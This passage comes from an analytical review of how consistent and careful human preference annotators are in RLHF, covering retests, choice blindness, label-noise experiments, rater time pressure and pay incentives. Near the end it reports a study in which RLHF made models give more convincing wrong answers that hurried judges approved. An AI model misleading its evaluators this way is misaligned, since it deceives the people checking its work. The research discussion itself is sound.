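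It is also unclear how often unstable scores would change the preference label. If someone scores everything 20 points higher one day, the same answer still ranks first. The person who gave the Kanye answer 87 and then 54 would have preferred it both times to an answer they scored at 40. But when two answers are nearly tied, a shift of a few points in one score can change which one ranks first. Slovic's early work with Sarah Lichtenstein even showed that people can choose one option but give the other the higher number. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their slider adds some noise within each person's scores, because scoring is more demanding than ranking.

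### The reactor prompts

PluriHarms lets researchers test whether wording affects ratings when the underlying request stays the same. In the most extreme case, one annotator scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues consider the requests equivalent and see the gap as a constructed preference, in which the annotator reacted to technical phrasing rather than the danger.

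But the requests may not seem equivalent to everyone. The one that received 100 mentions ignoring alarms. The one that received 0 mentions maximising power output, which sounds more like an engineering goal, though it also involves suppressing automatic shutdown. Annotators as a group scored the alarm version 80 and the other 65, so the wording seems to have affected many of them in the same direction. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. The annotator may also have entered the 0 by mistake.

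Across the three supposedly equivalent pairs, 71% of annotators' paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. Gaps of over 30 points occurred in only 5% of cases for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, but in 24% for the reactor pair and 22% for a pair about finding security flaws in software. Annotators may find technical requests harder to judge, or may score more consistently when a question is obviously harmless.

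On the four pairs where the researchers expected a difference, annotators scored the milder request more than 15 points higher in 8% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for a scene in which children torment a stray cat, and 6 to a more graphic version. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret such reversals as non-attitudes because they can't think of any coherent set of values that would produce them.

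If one counts only these reversals and the gaps of more than 30 points on equivalent pairs, 78 of the 673 cases (12%) are inconsistent, about a third of the headline rate.

### Why consistent annotators gave harsher scores

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that random errors do not cancel out, because inconsistent annotators are also more lenient. To measure each annotator's inconsistency, they grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated how much the annotator's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation they would expect if they had picked requests at random from everything that annotator scored. A ratio near 1 means that the theme made no difference to how widely the scores varied. Annotators averaged below 1, so their scores varied less within themes than they would across randomly picked requests.

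Annotators with lower ratios gave higher harm scores (r = −0.65). The half with the lowest ratios scored requests 13 points higher on average than the other half.

However, this ratio compares scores for different requests, so it is not a retest. PluriHarms deliberately contains both mild and serious requests on the same theme. Suppose one annotator scores all six requests about weapons between 95 and 100, while another gives three mild ones 30 and three serious ones 90. The second annotator will look less consistent, even if they would give the same scores next week.

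The annotator who scores all six near 100 is also harsher, and has little room to vary. Harsh scoring may therefore produce a low ratio, and the correlation would then be weak evidence that stable opinions are stricter. Dividing by each annotator's overall variation partly corrects for this, because someone who scores everything near 100 varies little overall, but it doesn't correct for someone who scores harmless topics low and anything about weapons near 100.

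The same problem affects the paper's most prominent result, that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators, with a score of 50 dividing harmful from harmless. According to the appendix, the verdict changed on 17 requests when the panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. But 17 of 150 requests is 11%. The reported 18.6% is close to the two results combined, which is 28 of 150, or 18.7%.

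If the remaining annotators score 13 points higher, requests just below 50 will reverse to "harmful" whether or not consistency is the cause. PluriHarms has many such requests, because Li and colleagues aimed to take 64% of the dataset's requests from the middle three of their 11 harm levels. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would produce a better reward model.

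### Inattention

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among annotators who passed attention checks and scored clear-cut items consistently. They add that the inconsistencies depend on wording and content, which random lapses would not explain.

Li and colleagues planted three attention checks among the PluriHarms requests and excluded the eight people who failed any of them. The remaining annotators were certainly not scoring at random, since they gave plainly harmful requests an average score of 92 and plainly harmless ones 7. But a person can pass three checks and still lose focus at some point in 150 requests. The link with content is also weaker evidence than it seems, because in PRISM it comes partly from the rules for classifying cases. A routine greeting is a likely place for attention to lapse, so the scores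 of 10, 50 and 100 fit inattention at least as well as they fit a non-attitude.

Inattention and the lack of an opinion are both noise for a reward model, but they call for different remedies. Shorter sessions might reduce inattention, though they would not give an annotator an opinion about a greeting. Screening people by background would probably not help with either, since age, education, politics and personality hardly predicted an annotator's inconsistency ratio.

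### A three-day retest of preference labels

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), by researchers at the University of Cambridge and four other universities, studied whether people like chatbots to use stored facts about them. It also tested directly whether people repeat their own judgments. Participants supplied some personal information and questions they had asked ChatGPT. For each question, they compared two new answers, only one of which used the personal information, on a five-step scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

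Annotators preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons where they had originally called that answer "much better" (74%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better" (59%).

If errors are independent, 68% means that people make their usual choice about 80% of the time. The same calculation gives 85% for strong preferences and 71% for slight ones. These figures are rough because the calculation assumes two options, and this scale had a middle one. Someone who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" neither repeated their preference nor reversed it. The middle option also lowers the rate expected by chance. If people answered at random but chose "about the same" as often as participants did in the full study, they would repeat their original preference about 41% of the time.

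With only 75 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and the uncertainty is even greater because just ten people made the comparisons. The difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, although it is in the direction expected if labels are reports.

Other features of the study could have pushed the rate up or down. Some participants may have remembered their earlier choices. Others may have had good reasons to change their minds. One question, for example, was about when to work on a presentation due the next day, and the best answer may have looked different three days later. Participants also judged answers to their own questions, whereas most paid annotators have to guess what a stranger wanted. Annotators with detailed guidelines and training might be more consistent, but the study included none.

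The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on the "much better" labels. Anthropic had likewise left out its crowdworkers' weakest preferences.

Annotators failed to repeat even their strong preferences about a quarter of the time. This weakens the case that strong disagreements between annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are mostly differences of taste, because some of those annotators might also have disagreed with themselves a few days later.

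Measuring how often annotators repeat their own choices could show how much of the disagreement between them is of this kind. Suppose one annotator picks answer A 80% of the time and another picks it 60% of the time. If each choice is independent, they will repeat their own choices 68% and 52% of the time, an average of 60%, and agree with each other 56% of the time. The 4-point gap is the square of the difference between their tendencies (0.2² = 0.04), so average self-agreement can never be lower than agreement with each other. If annotators agree with themselves much more often than with one another on the same pairs, they have different preferences.

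The 68% retest rate is within the 63 to 80% range that other studies found for agreement between different people. Annotators' own inconsistency could therefore explain much of the disagreement between them, but the comparison is only suggestive because the figures come from different pairs and different annotators. Measuring both rates on the same pairs would not be expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest having annotators repeat 5 to 8% of their items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project.

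## Annotators who did not notice that their choice had been swapped

Researchers can also test a choice by secretly reversing it just after the annotator makes it and seeing whether the annotator objects. In a 2026 experiment with 50 people from Prolific, participants objected to only 18 of 200 reversals (9%). Psychologists call the failure to notice such a reversal "choice blindness". It is a good reason to distrust the explanations annotators write for their labels, but a much weaker reason to distrust the labels.

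### Swapped chatbot replies

Each participant compared 20 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. They saw each conversation with two replies side by side and chose the better one. For ten of the pairs, they then had to explain their choice on a new page, which showed a single reply under the words "You selected this response as the better one." On four of these ten pages, the reply shown was the one they had rejected.

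Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four swaps. The other 11 caught 18 of their 44 swaps. A swap counted as detected only if the participant wrote that the reply was not the one they had chosen. Participants who only criticised the reply, or who noticed the swap but didn't mention it, counted as having missed it.

The reasons participants wrote are more informative than the detection rate. Language models sorted all 200 by which reply they described. In 69 cases (34.5%), the reason fitted the reply that the participant had originally chosen. One person wrote that it "went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do", which was true of the chosen reply but not of the one on the screen. In 42 cases (21%), the reason fitted the swapped reply. One participant praised its "clear list of steps", which the reply they had chosen did not have. Another 71 reasons (35.5%), such as "Good response.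 I like it", could have been about either reply. In the remaining 18 cases, the participant noticed the swap. Some reasons were hard to classify, and a second review of those traced to the swapped reply moved 13 to other categories.

In the 69 cases in the first group, participants seem to have overlooked what was on the page rather than not known what they had chosen. They had read both replies moments earlier and had little reason to read one again, so they may have written their reasons from memory. Participants clearly defended a choice they had not made only in the 42 cases where their reasons fitted the swapped reply, though some of those who gave vague reasons could have done so too.

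### What written reasons are worth

In the original demonstration of choice blindness, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for their reasons. In three of 15 rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed 13% of these swaps at once, and at most 26% including those they identified afterwards. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a swap.

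People's reasons for the swapped choices were about as long, detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for the real ones. Some praised features that only the swapped face had. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for example by mentioning a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn.

A fluent, specific reason is therefore weak evidence of why someone made a choice. Even a reason that accurately describes the chosen option may not be what caused the choice. In experiments reported in 1977 by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people choosing between identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair on the right, but said they chose it for qualities such as colour.

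This matters for datasets like NVIDIA's, in which annotators had to justify every preference in writing. These justifications can reveal some mistakes, such as praise for a fact that the answer does not contain. They are less useful for showing whether an annotator preferred an answer for its accuracy or its length, because someone swayed by length could sincerely write about accuracy. To separate the two, researchers would have to vary the length while keeping the facts the same.

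### Why people miss a swap

Johansson and colleagues left open whether people who miss a swap had a real preference, writing that their experiment "warrants no conclusions about the mechanisms" behind the effect. Later experiments suggest that many people who miss swaps do have preferences, and that some notice the swap without saying so.

In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), Taya, Gupta and colleagues ran a computer version in Singapore in which 32 people typed their reasons, as annotators would. Participants reported only 17% of the swaps at the time. When they rated each face separately soon afterwards, they still rated the face they had originally chosen above the one they had rejected, by an average of 0.38 standard deviations for swapped pairs. The gap was 0.68 for pairs they had not been asked to explain, so the swap had weakened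 their preference without reversing it. About two weeks later, the 25 people who returned showed nearly the same gap for both kinds of pair (0.55 and 0.54), so their original choices still predicted their ratings, which arbitrary choices would not have done.

In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014), Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach altered people's ratings instead of swapping their choices. Participants rated how sympathetic faces looked from 1 to 10, and later had to explain scores that the researchers had secretly moved by three points. They noticed 41% of the changes. When the researchers then revealed that some scores were false and asked for the originals, participants gave the exact score in 43% of cases where they had missed the change and 52% where they had noticed it, a difference that could be due to chance. They gave the altered score in only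 about 3% of cases. Some may have judged the face afresh instead of remembering their score, but either way their judgment had mostly stayed the same.

Participants may also notice a swap without objecting, because a website's record of what they clicked is usually right and they may assume that they clicked the wrong button. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this with 64 people. In their main experiment, participants chose between colour photographs, and only 10 of 41 commented on the first swap. After the researchers explained the trick, 31 of the 41 identified that pair as swapped. Across all eight swaps, participants later identified 83% of those they had not commented on. Many said they had blamed a wrong key press or a computer error. Among the ten who never commented on any swap, nine thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment,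 and eight said they had given reasons for them anyway.

Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that people notice swaps without reporting them, but its strength depends on the material. When they used black-and-white faces, as Johansson and colleagues had, participants later identified only 29% of the unreported swaps. Some may also have worked out which pairs were swapped only after hearing about the trick. Participants' pupils widened more after unreported swaps than after genuine choices, which suggests surprise but not necessarily conscious awareness. These results don't show how many of the 182 missed swaps in the chatbot experiment were noticed silently.

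Participants in that experiment also could not compare the two replies while writing, whereas annotators on many platforms can see both throughout. Some participants may have changed their minds when they saw the rejected reply presented as their choice, which would be expected if people partly construct their preferences while answering.

A missed swap is weak evidence that someone had no preference, because people with real preferences also miss swaps. Suppose people with no preference miss 95% of swaps, people with a definite preference miss 85%, and each group makes half of all choices. A missed swap then raises the probability that the person had no preference from 50% to only 53%.

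### A 56% match with the original labels

More troubling for the labels, participants' choices in the chatbot experiment matched the existing labels in Anthropic's dataset only 56.1% of the time. Random clicking would have matched 50%. That is a kappa of about 0.12, lower than the 0.26 between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. With 1,000 choices, the match was probably better than chance, but only slightly.

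Carelessness could explain this, but so could the task. The dataset mixes comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness, while participants only had to pick the better reply. Someone who preferred a helpful answer to a refusal could therefore disagree with the label without making a mistake. The original annotators had also written the messages themselves and knew what they wanted. The experimenter used short replies and set the minimum difference between the two at just over a tenth of their characters, so some pairs may have been very similar.

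If many pairs were close in quality, participants had little reason to object when the page showed the wrong reply as their choice, and the 91% miss rate might not apply to pairs with an obvious winner. Evidence from studies using faces is mixed. Johansson and colleagues found that people noticed swaps no more often when the two faces looked different. Grassi and colleagues found that people reported more swaps when the faces differed in attractiveness and when people had been confident in their choice.

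### Training reward models on reversed labels

The chatbot study also tested how much wrong labels damage a reward model. The experimenter reversed the labels on a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs and trained two reward models on the result, one with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 2 billion. Both models then scored 8,552 pairs with intact labels.

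As more labels were reversed, the models' scores for the two answers in a pair moved closer together. The average margin between the chosen and rejected answers' scores halved when an estimated 16.3% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer higher, changed much less. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

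The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this, since random reversals shrink the fitted gap but leave the ranking intact as long as they affect fewer than half the labels. If a share s of labels is reversed at random and a fraction p of annotators would choose answer A, the share of labels favouring A becomes

p′ = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

If 90% of annotators would choose A from a pair, reversing 16.3% of the labels lowers A's share to 77% and the fitted gap from 2.2 points to 1.2. With 32.6% reversed, the formula predicts a gap of 0.6, so the larger model's scores fell less than expected.

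Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, found the same pattern in four preference datasets. As they reversed more labels, their reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, but most stayed on the same side of it. With 30% of labels reversed, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy.

Accuracy figures understate the damage because random guessing gets half the pairs right. If a model's accuracy drops from 70% with clean labels to 63%, it keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing. In the 2026 experiment, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 17.4 points when half the labels were reversed, which made the labels random. The 4.5 points it lost when 30% were reversed were therefore about a quarter of what it could lose. With 30% reversed, it also ranked 20% of test pairs differently from the model trained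 on intact labels. Most of these changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure, and some might have occurred in any retraining.

How researchers add noise matters when comparing such results. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell only from 84.3% to 80.4% when 25% of training labels were random. But a random label is often right by luck, so randomizing 25% of labels is milder than reversing 25%.

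The difference between 16.3% and 32.6% suggests that larger models may be more robust, but two models are too few to establish a trend. In Shen and colleagues' tests on Anthropic's data, however, a model with 7 billion parameters kept only 79% of its best accuracy when 30% of labels were reversed, while two much smaller models kept 89% and 90%.

### Which errors matter

A smaller margin may be harmless, because a developer can scale the scores up before using them. The harm comes from changes in the ranking and from what the model learns in place of the missing information.

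One such substitute is length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with intact labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. With half the labels reversed, the scores shrank towards zero, but their order followed length more closely than at any other noise level. The experimenter also used the reward models to select the best of several answers, and checked the selections with a separate reference model. Selection improved the reference score by 0.335 when the reward model was trained on intact labels, but by almost nothing when half the labels were reversed. The reward model trained with half the labels reversed still gave its selections higher and higher scores as the number of answers increased.

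The experimenter also reversed labels in selected groups of pairs, instead of at random. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins did more harm than reversing the 30% with the largest. Reversing all the close pairs consistently trains the model toward the wrong side of fine distinctions, much as a shared bias would, whereas annotators' guesses would mostly cancel out. The reversal can therefore do harm even if either answer would be acceptable on any one close pair.

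*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports an apparently opposite result, that reversing the 20% of labels with the weakest measured preference improved a reward model. The researchers concluded that these labels had been wrong to begin with. The two results are compatible if the labels reversed in this study were mostly incorrect and those reversed in the other were mostly correct.

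Random reversals are only a stand-in for annotators' errors. The 91% of swaps that participants missed does not estimate how many labels are wrong, because the swaps happened after participants had chosen. Anthropic's labels also contained errors before the experimenter reversed any of them. If 12% to 25% were already wrong, the smaller model's margin halved when roughly 25% to 33% of all labels were wrong.

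Real errors also depend on which answers are being compared. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tested training methods on labels that were more or less likely to be reversed depending on features of the answers, including length. As reversals increased, accuracy fell sharply for all the existing methods, and fastest for two that train the language model directly on labels. If annotators tend to make mistakes when the worse answer is longer, a reward model can learn that longer answers are better.

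## Time limits and minimal effort: Google's contract raters

Haste is one likely source of errors in real labels. In 2023, contract workers who rated answers from Google's chatbot Bard said they had as little as three minutes for some tasks, which is barely enough to read two long answers. In the research projects that recorded times, annotators typically spent five to seven minutes on a pair. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigns annotators different time limits, so the effect of these limits on preference labels is unknown.

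### What the raters reported

The most detailed account is Bloomberg's *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), which draws on interviews with six of Google's contract workers and on some of their instructions. The workers came from outside companies such as Appen and Accenture, and some earned as little as $14 an hour. They checked whether Bard's answers were based on evidence, rated how helpful the answers were, and sometimes compared two answers, for example about Florida's ban on gender-affirming care. Some tasks had a three-minute deadline. The workers had no special expertise in the subjects, which ranged from medication doses to state laws.

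Google did not ask for thorough checking. Workers had to make sure that answers contained nothing inaccurate or misleading, but they could rely on what they already knew or on a quick web search. For helpfulness ratings, Google told them, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". In one worked example, Google told raters to treat an error as minor when an answer about Michael Jackson dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. A rater who let such an error pass was following the rules, so the rating would be accurate by the standard raters were given.

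A rater with ten years' experience gave a similar account in a statement published by the Alphabet Workers Union. The rater said that raters often had two or three minutes for a task that took ten to verify, and that an automated system could lock slow raters out of paid work. Ed Stackhouse, an Appen worker who had written to Congress about the pace of work, also told Alba that an AI flagged slow workers. Google disputed this and said that Appen handled performance reviews. Appen did not respond to Alba. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* cites an Insider report in which other contractors said they ran out of time and guessed.

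In September 2025, the Guardian reported similar complaints from people who rated Google's AI answers for another contractor, GlobalLogic. Their complaints included a ten-minute limit on some tasks. One rater faced pressure to work faster while handling material on chemotherapy for bladder cancer, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, which summarised the story. The raters earned $16 to $21 an hour.

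Google replied to both reports that the ratings do not directly change its models. In 2023 it added that some raters who worried about accuracy may have been testing tone or presentation instead. A Google spokesperson quoted by Android Authority said the combined ratings help the company measure how well its systems work. If so, many of these ratings were evaluations rather than preference labels for training, though a company can still use evaluations to decide which version of a model to release. The raters told Alba that they did not know where the answers came from or where their feedback went, so they could not settle the question.

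Because Alba saw the documents, the three-minute deadlines and the rule on fact checking are fairly certain. It is much less clear how common the shortest deadlines were, or how many ratings were wrong as a result. The evidence on those points is what a few workers said, and some of them were campaigning for better conditions.

### Satisficing

The idea of satisficing, or doing just enough, comes from the economist Herbert Simon. In 1991, the psychologist Jon Krosnick applied it to surveys. A careful respondent works out what a question means, searches memory for relevant information, combines it into a judgment and reports that judgment. In weak satisficing, the respondent takes all four steps but less thoroughly. In strong satisficing, the respondent skips the search and the judgment and gives any answer that looks reasonable. Krosnick argued that people satisfice more when a task is difficult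 and when they are less able or less motivated to do it.

All three conditions could apply to a Bard rater. One example in Google's instructions concerned the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Suppose a rater has three minutes to compare two 300-word answers on that subject. Adults read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute on average, according to a 2019 review by the psychologist Marc Brysbaert. Reading both answers once takes

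600 words ÷ 238 words per minute ≈ 2.5 minutes

This leaves 29 seconds to check the doses, compare the answers and enter a rating. Two 360-word answers would take the whole three minutes to read. With a ten-minute limit, the rater would have seven and a half minutes left after reading two 300-word answers.

The task is difficult because each answer may contain a dozen claims, and a rater without medical training is poorly equipped to verify them. Raters are likely to be less motivated when they earn $14 an hour, never learn what happens to their ratings and fear a penalty for being slow.

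Krosnick's theory suggests that this rater will make little effort, perhaps clicking at random or picking the answer with the more polished opening lines. Raters can also save time by asking a chatbot to choose.

### How long annotators take

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, timed annotators as they compared two long answers to deliberately difficult questions about a document. A plain choice between the two took 419 seconds, after the researchers removed outliers to reduce the effect of breaks. On 100 items that all the annotators judged, kappa was 0.47, equivalent to raw agreement of about 73%.

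Reading probably took up much of that time. When annotators also marked the passages they liked or disliked, they highlighted about 415 words per answer. Two answers therefore came to at least 830 words, or three and a half minutes of reading, unless the highlights overlapped. Annotators also had to read the question and consult the document.

Marking passages added only 36 seconds, bringing the total to 455, even though annotators marked about ten passages per pair and ticked about four reasons for each passage, or roughly 40 ticks in all. CH-Wang and colleagues think annotators already work out their reasons when they choose between A and B, so recording them takes little extra time. But annotators may also have reread less, or read less closely, when they had boxes to tick.

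*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a wider range of times. Seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories written by language models and made six choices about each pair. The median time per pair was 5.2 minutes, but individual students' medians ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. Two students agreed on which story was better overall only 52% of the time, which is about chance. These students took almost as long as CH-Wang's annotators but agreed far less, so spending several minutes on a pair does not guarantee agreement. They may have disagreed because the stories were too close in quality or because the choice was too much a matter of taste.

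The fastest student's time of 108 seconds is hard to reconcile with ordinary reading. Even at 500 words a minute, reading the two 450-word stories would take all of that time and leave none for the six choices. The researchers kept this student's data because the student was an English major and professional reader who worked at a steady pace. They also found that leaving the student out changed the results by only 2 to 4 percentage points, about as much as leaving out some of the slower students.

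This last check cannot rule out careless clicking, because in a group of seven, a student who clicks at random moves the average less than one with strong preferences does. Overall, the students preferred the story from the "reasoning" model, a type trained to work through a problem before answering, 55.2% of the time. If one student had clicked at random, leaving that student out would have raised the figure only to 56.1%.

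The fastest student's choices are better evidence. In one set of 20 pairs comparing GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o, this student chose GPT-5's story 16 times. Random clicking would produce a split that lopsided only about 1% of the time. The student may have read quickly and had a real preference, or may have used a shortcut. GPT-5's stories had shorter sentences, which a reader can notice at a glance, and the students as a group tended to favour stories with shorter sentences.

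### Fatigue and repeated labels

Fatigue can also make annotators careless, even without a deadline. Three of the seven students who compared stories reported fatigue. One thought it would have changed their answers, and the other two said it might have.

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, looked for signs of fatigue in a project that lasted about ten weeks. Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. These labels record sentiment rather than preference, but the software logged when the students entered each one. Agreement between the students (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, most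 clearly for two of the students. The researchers interpret the longer runs as labelling on "autopilot".

However, run length also depends on how common each label is. If tweets come in random order, the average run is 1 divided by the chance that two successive labels differ. The final dataset is 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an average run of 1.62 even without autopilot. If only 5% of the tweets in a batch were positive and the rest were split evenly between negative and neutral, the average would be 1.83. A change in the mix of tweets could explain much of the growth in run length.

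Preference labels would allow a cleaner test. If the two answers appear in random order, a careful annotator should choose the left one about half the time, whatever their tastes, so their runs of consecutive "left" or "right" labels should average about two labels long.

The students' speed did not predict how well they agreed. Their median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but the largest speed-up came well before the sharpest drop in agreement. They also spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on.

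Agreement depended much more on whether the students labelled a tweet at about the same time. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for tweets whose labels spanned more than a day. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who worked at the same time had similar energy levels and similar ideas about borderline cases. But the students may also have sat together and discussed the tweets, even though the software hid their labels from each other. If so, discussion inflated the early agreement, and its decline is weak evidence of fatigue.

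### Judging against the clock

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people only 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. The tasks were questions about a long text and programming problems, and the answers came from the same models before and after RLHF. RLHF made the answers more convincing but did not make the models better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 points for the programming problems.

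The models were weak by current standards, and people judged single answers rather than pairs, but the experiment is still good evidence that RLHF can produce errors that hurried people miss. Wen and colleagues compared models rather than time limits, so their results don't show how many more errors people would have caught with more time.

Researchers cannot answer that question from recorded times either. Annotators tend to spend longer on harder pairs, so their slow judgments could be less accurate than their quick ones even if extra time always helps. An experimenter would have to randomly assign annotators a limit of, say, three or ten minutes on the same pairs. Some pairs could contain a known error, and some could appear twice. If a short deadline makes people click at random, they should choose less consistently when a pair reappears. If it makes them rely on a shortcut, they may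 repeat their choices just as often but miss more of the errors.

### Pay and checking

A flat fee can also encourage haste. Each student who compared stories received $100 for all 60 pairs. The fastest averaged 131 seconds a pair and so earned about $46 an hour, not counting training. A student who took 418 seconds a pair would have earned about $14 an hour.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, modeled mathematically how employers could encourage more care. In their model, an annotator judges a share η of the pairs carefully and chooses at random for the rest. Care takes effort that the employer cannot see, so an annotator on fixed pay gains by choosing at random more often. The employer can discourage this by checking a sample of labels and tying pay to the result.

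An employer can check whether annotators are careful by comparing their labels with an expert's. This works poorly when many pairs are close, because careful annotators will then often disagree with the expert too. For three of the four preference datasets they examined, Liu and colleagues calculated that an employer would need to check 100 to 500 labels per annotator to identify careless annotators reasonably well, even under ideal conditions. An employer with that much expert time available could have the experts do the labelling instead.

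Liu and colleagues prefer to show annotators some pairs twice. In their model, the chance of getting the same label both times is

P(same label) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ is the chance that even a careful annotator has no stable preference and in effect guesses the second time. In the three-day retest by researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere, people repeated 68% of their preferences. Ignoring that study's middle option, η(1 − δ) would be 0.36. This could mean that people with perfectly stable preferences judged only 36% of pairs carefully. It could also mean that they judged every pair carefully but had no stable preference on 64% of them. An employer who wants to measure effort this way needs a separate estimate of δ.

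Liu and colleagues also compared two ways of paying for results. Annotators receive a bonus if enough of their checked labels pass under a pass-or-fail scheme, while their pay rises steadily with the share that pass under a linear scheme. Both schemes fall short of what the employer could achieve by observing effort directly. The shortfall shrinks as the number of checks, n, grows, in proportion to 1/n under the linear scheme and 1/√(n log n) under the pass-or-fail scheme. Checking 400 labels instead of 100 would cut the shortfall to about a quarter under linear pay, but only to a little under half under pass-or-fail pay.

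These results assume that a careless annotator chooses at random. An annotator who always picks the longer answer would pass every repeat check with almost no effort, by making the same choice each time. Paying for consistency could therefore replace random errors with a bias that annotators share. Comparing their labels with an expert's would reveal this shortcut only on pairs where the expert prefers the shorter answer.

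### Can strain change what annotators prefer?

Poor working conditions might also affect what annotators like, as well as how carefully they judge. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that people under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If many annotators shifted this way, they would share a bias.

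Suppose, as in one of their illustrations, that strain affects 20% of labels and makes annotators 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer in those cases. That answer's overall share then rises by 3 points. If the two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the comforting one is now chosen 53% of the time, which gives it a lead of 0.12 in the reward model's scores. In theory, reinforcement learning then multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. If λ is 0.1, the odds roughly triple.

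These numbers are assumptions rather than measurements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis, a method for auditing it and a plan for a pilot study, but no data from annotators. Most of the evidence they cite on psychological strain concerns content moderators, who see violent and abusive material, rather than people who compare chatbot answers.

Outsiders could test whether chatbots are unusually comforting when users are distressed, but companies may have designed them that way. A more direct test would be to check whether annotators choose validating answers more often as they see more distressing content. That would require records of what each annotator saw and when, which the companies keep private.

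## Confident wording and missed factual errors

Hurried annotators can't look up every claim, but they can tell immediately how confident an answer sounds. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone affects which errors annotators notice. When chatbots had hidden instructions to sound authoritative, annotators marked factual errors in 2% of the answers, while the researchers found them in 25%. When the chatbots were told to sound cautious, the figures were 7% and 12.5%. Later studies confirm that people distrust hedged answers, but the effect seems to disappear when people can see the correct answer. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with recent models or with a laboratory's own annotators.

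### What lowers an overall score

In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models and the rest by people. Annotators from Prolific saw two texts at a time. One group marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error, such as a factual error, repetition or refusal of a reasonable request. Another group scored the texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

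The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and inconsistencies with the prompt, such as a summary that changes a detail of the article, lowered it much less. Four types of error, all rare, had no measurable effect.

Refusals had the most weight in the overall scores even though annotators marked them in only about 2% of texts, compared with 6% for factual errors. The people who gave the scores may have missed the factual errors, whereas refusals are obvious, so the low weight of factual errors doesn't prove that people care little about truth. Annotators also agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on a chance-corrected scale) than about refusals (0.94), and unreliable marks make an error's effect on the scores look smaller than it is.

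Using an error checklist seems to change what annotators reward. The annotators who marked errors also gave overall scores, and their scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than the scores from the group that did not mark errors. NVIDIA's annotators, who rated correctness before comparing answers, may therefore give facts more weight than annotators who only choose between two answers.

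### Assertive and cautious answers

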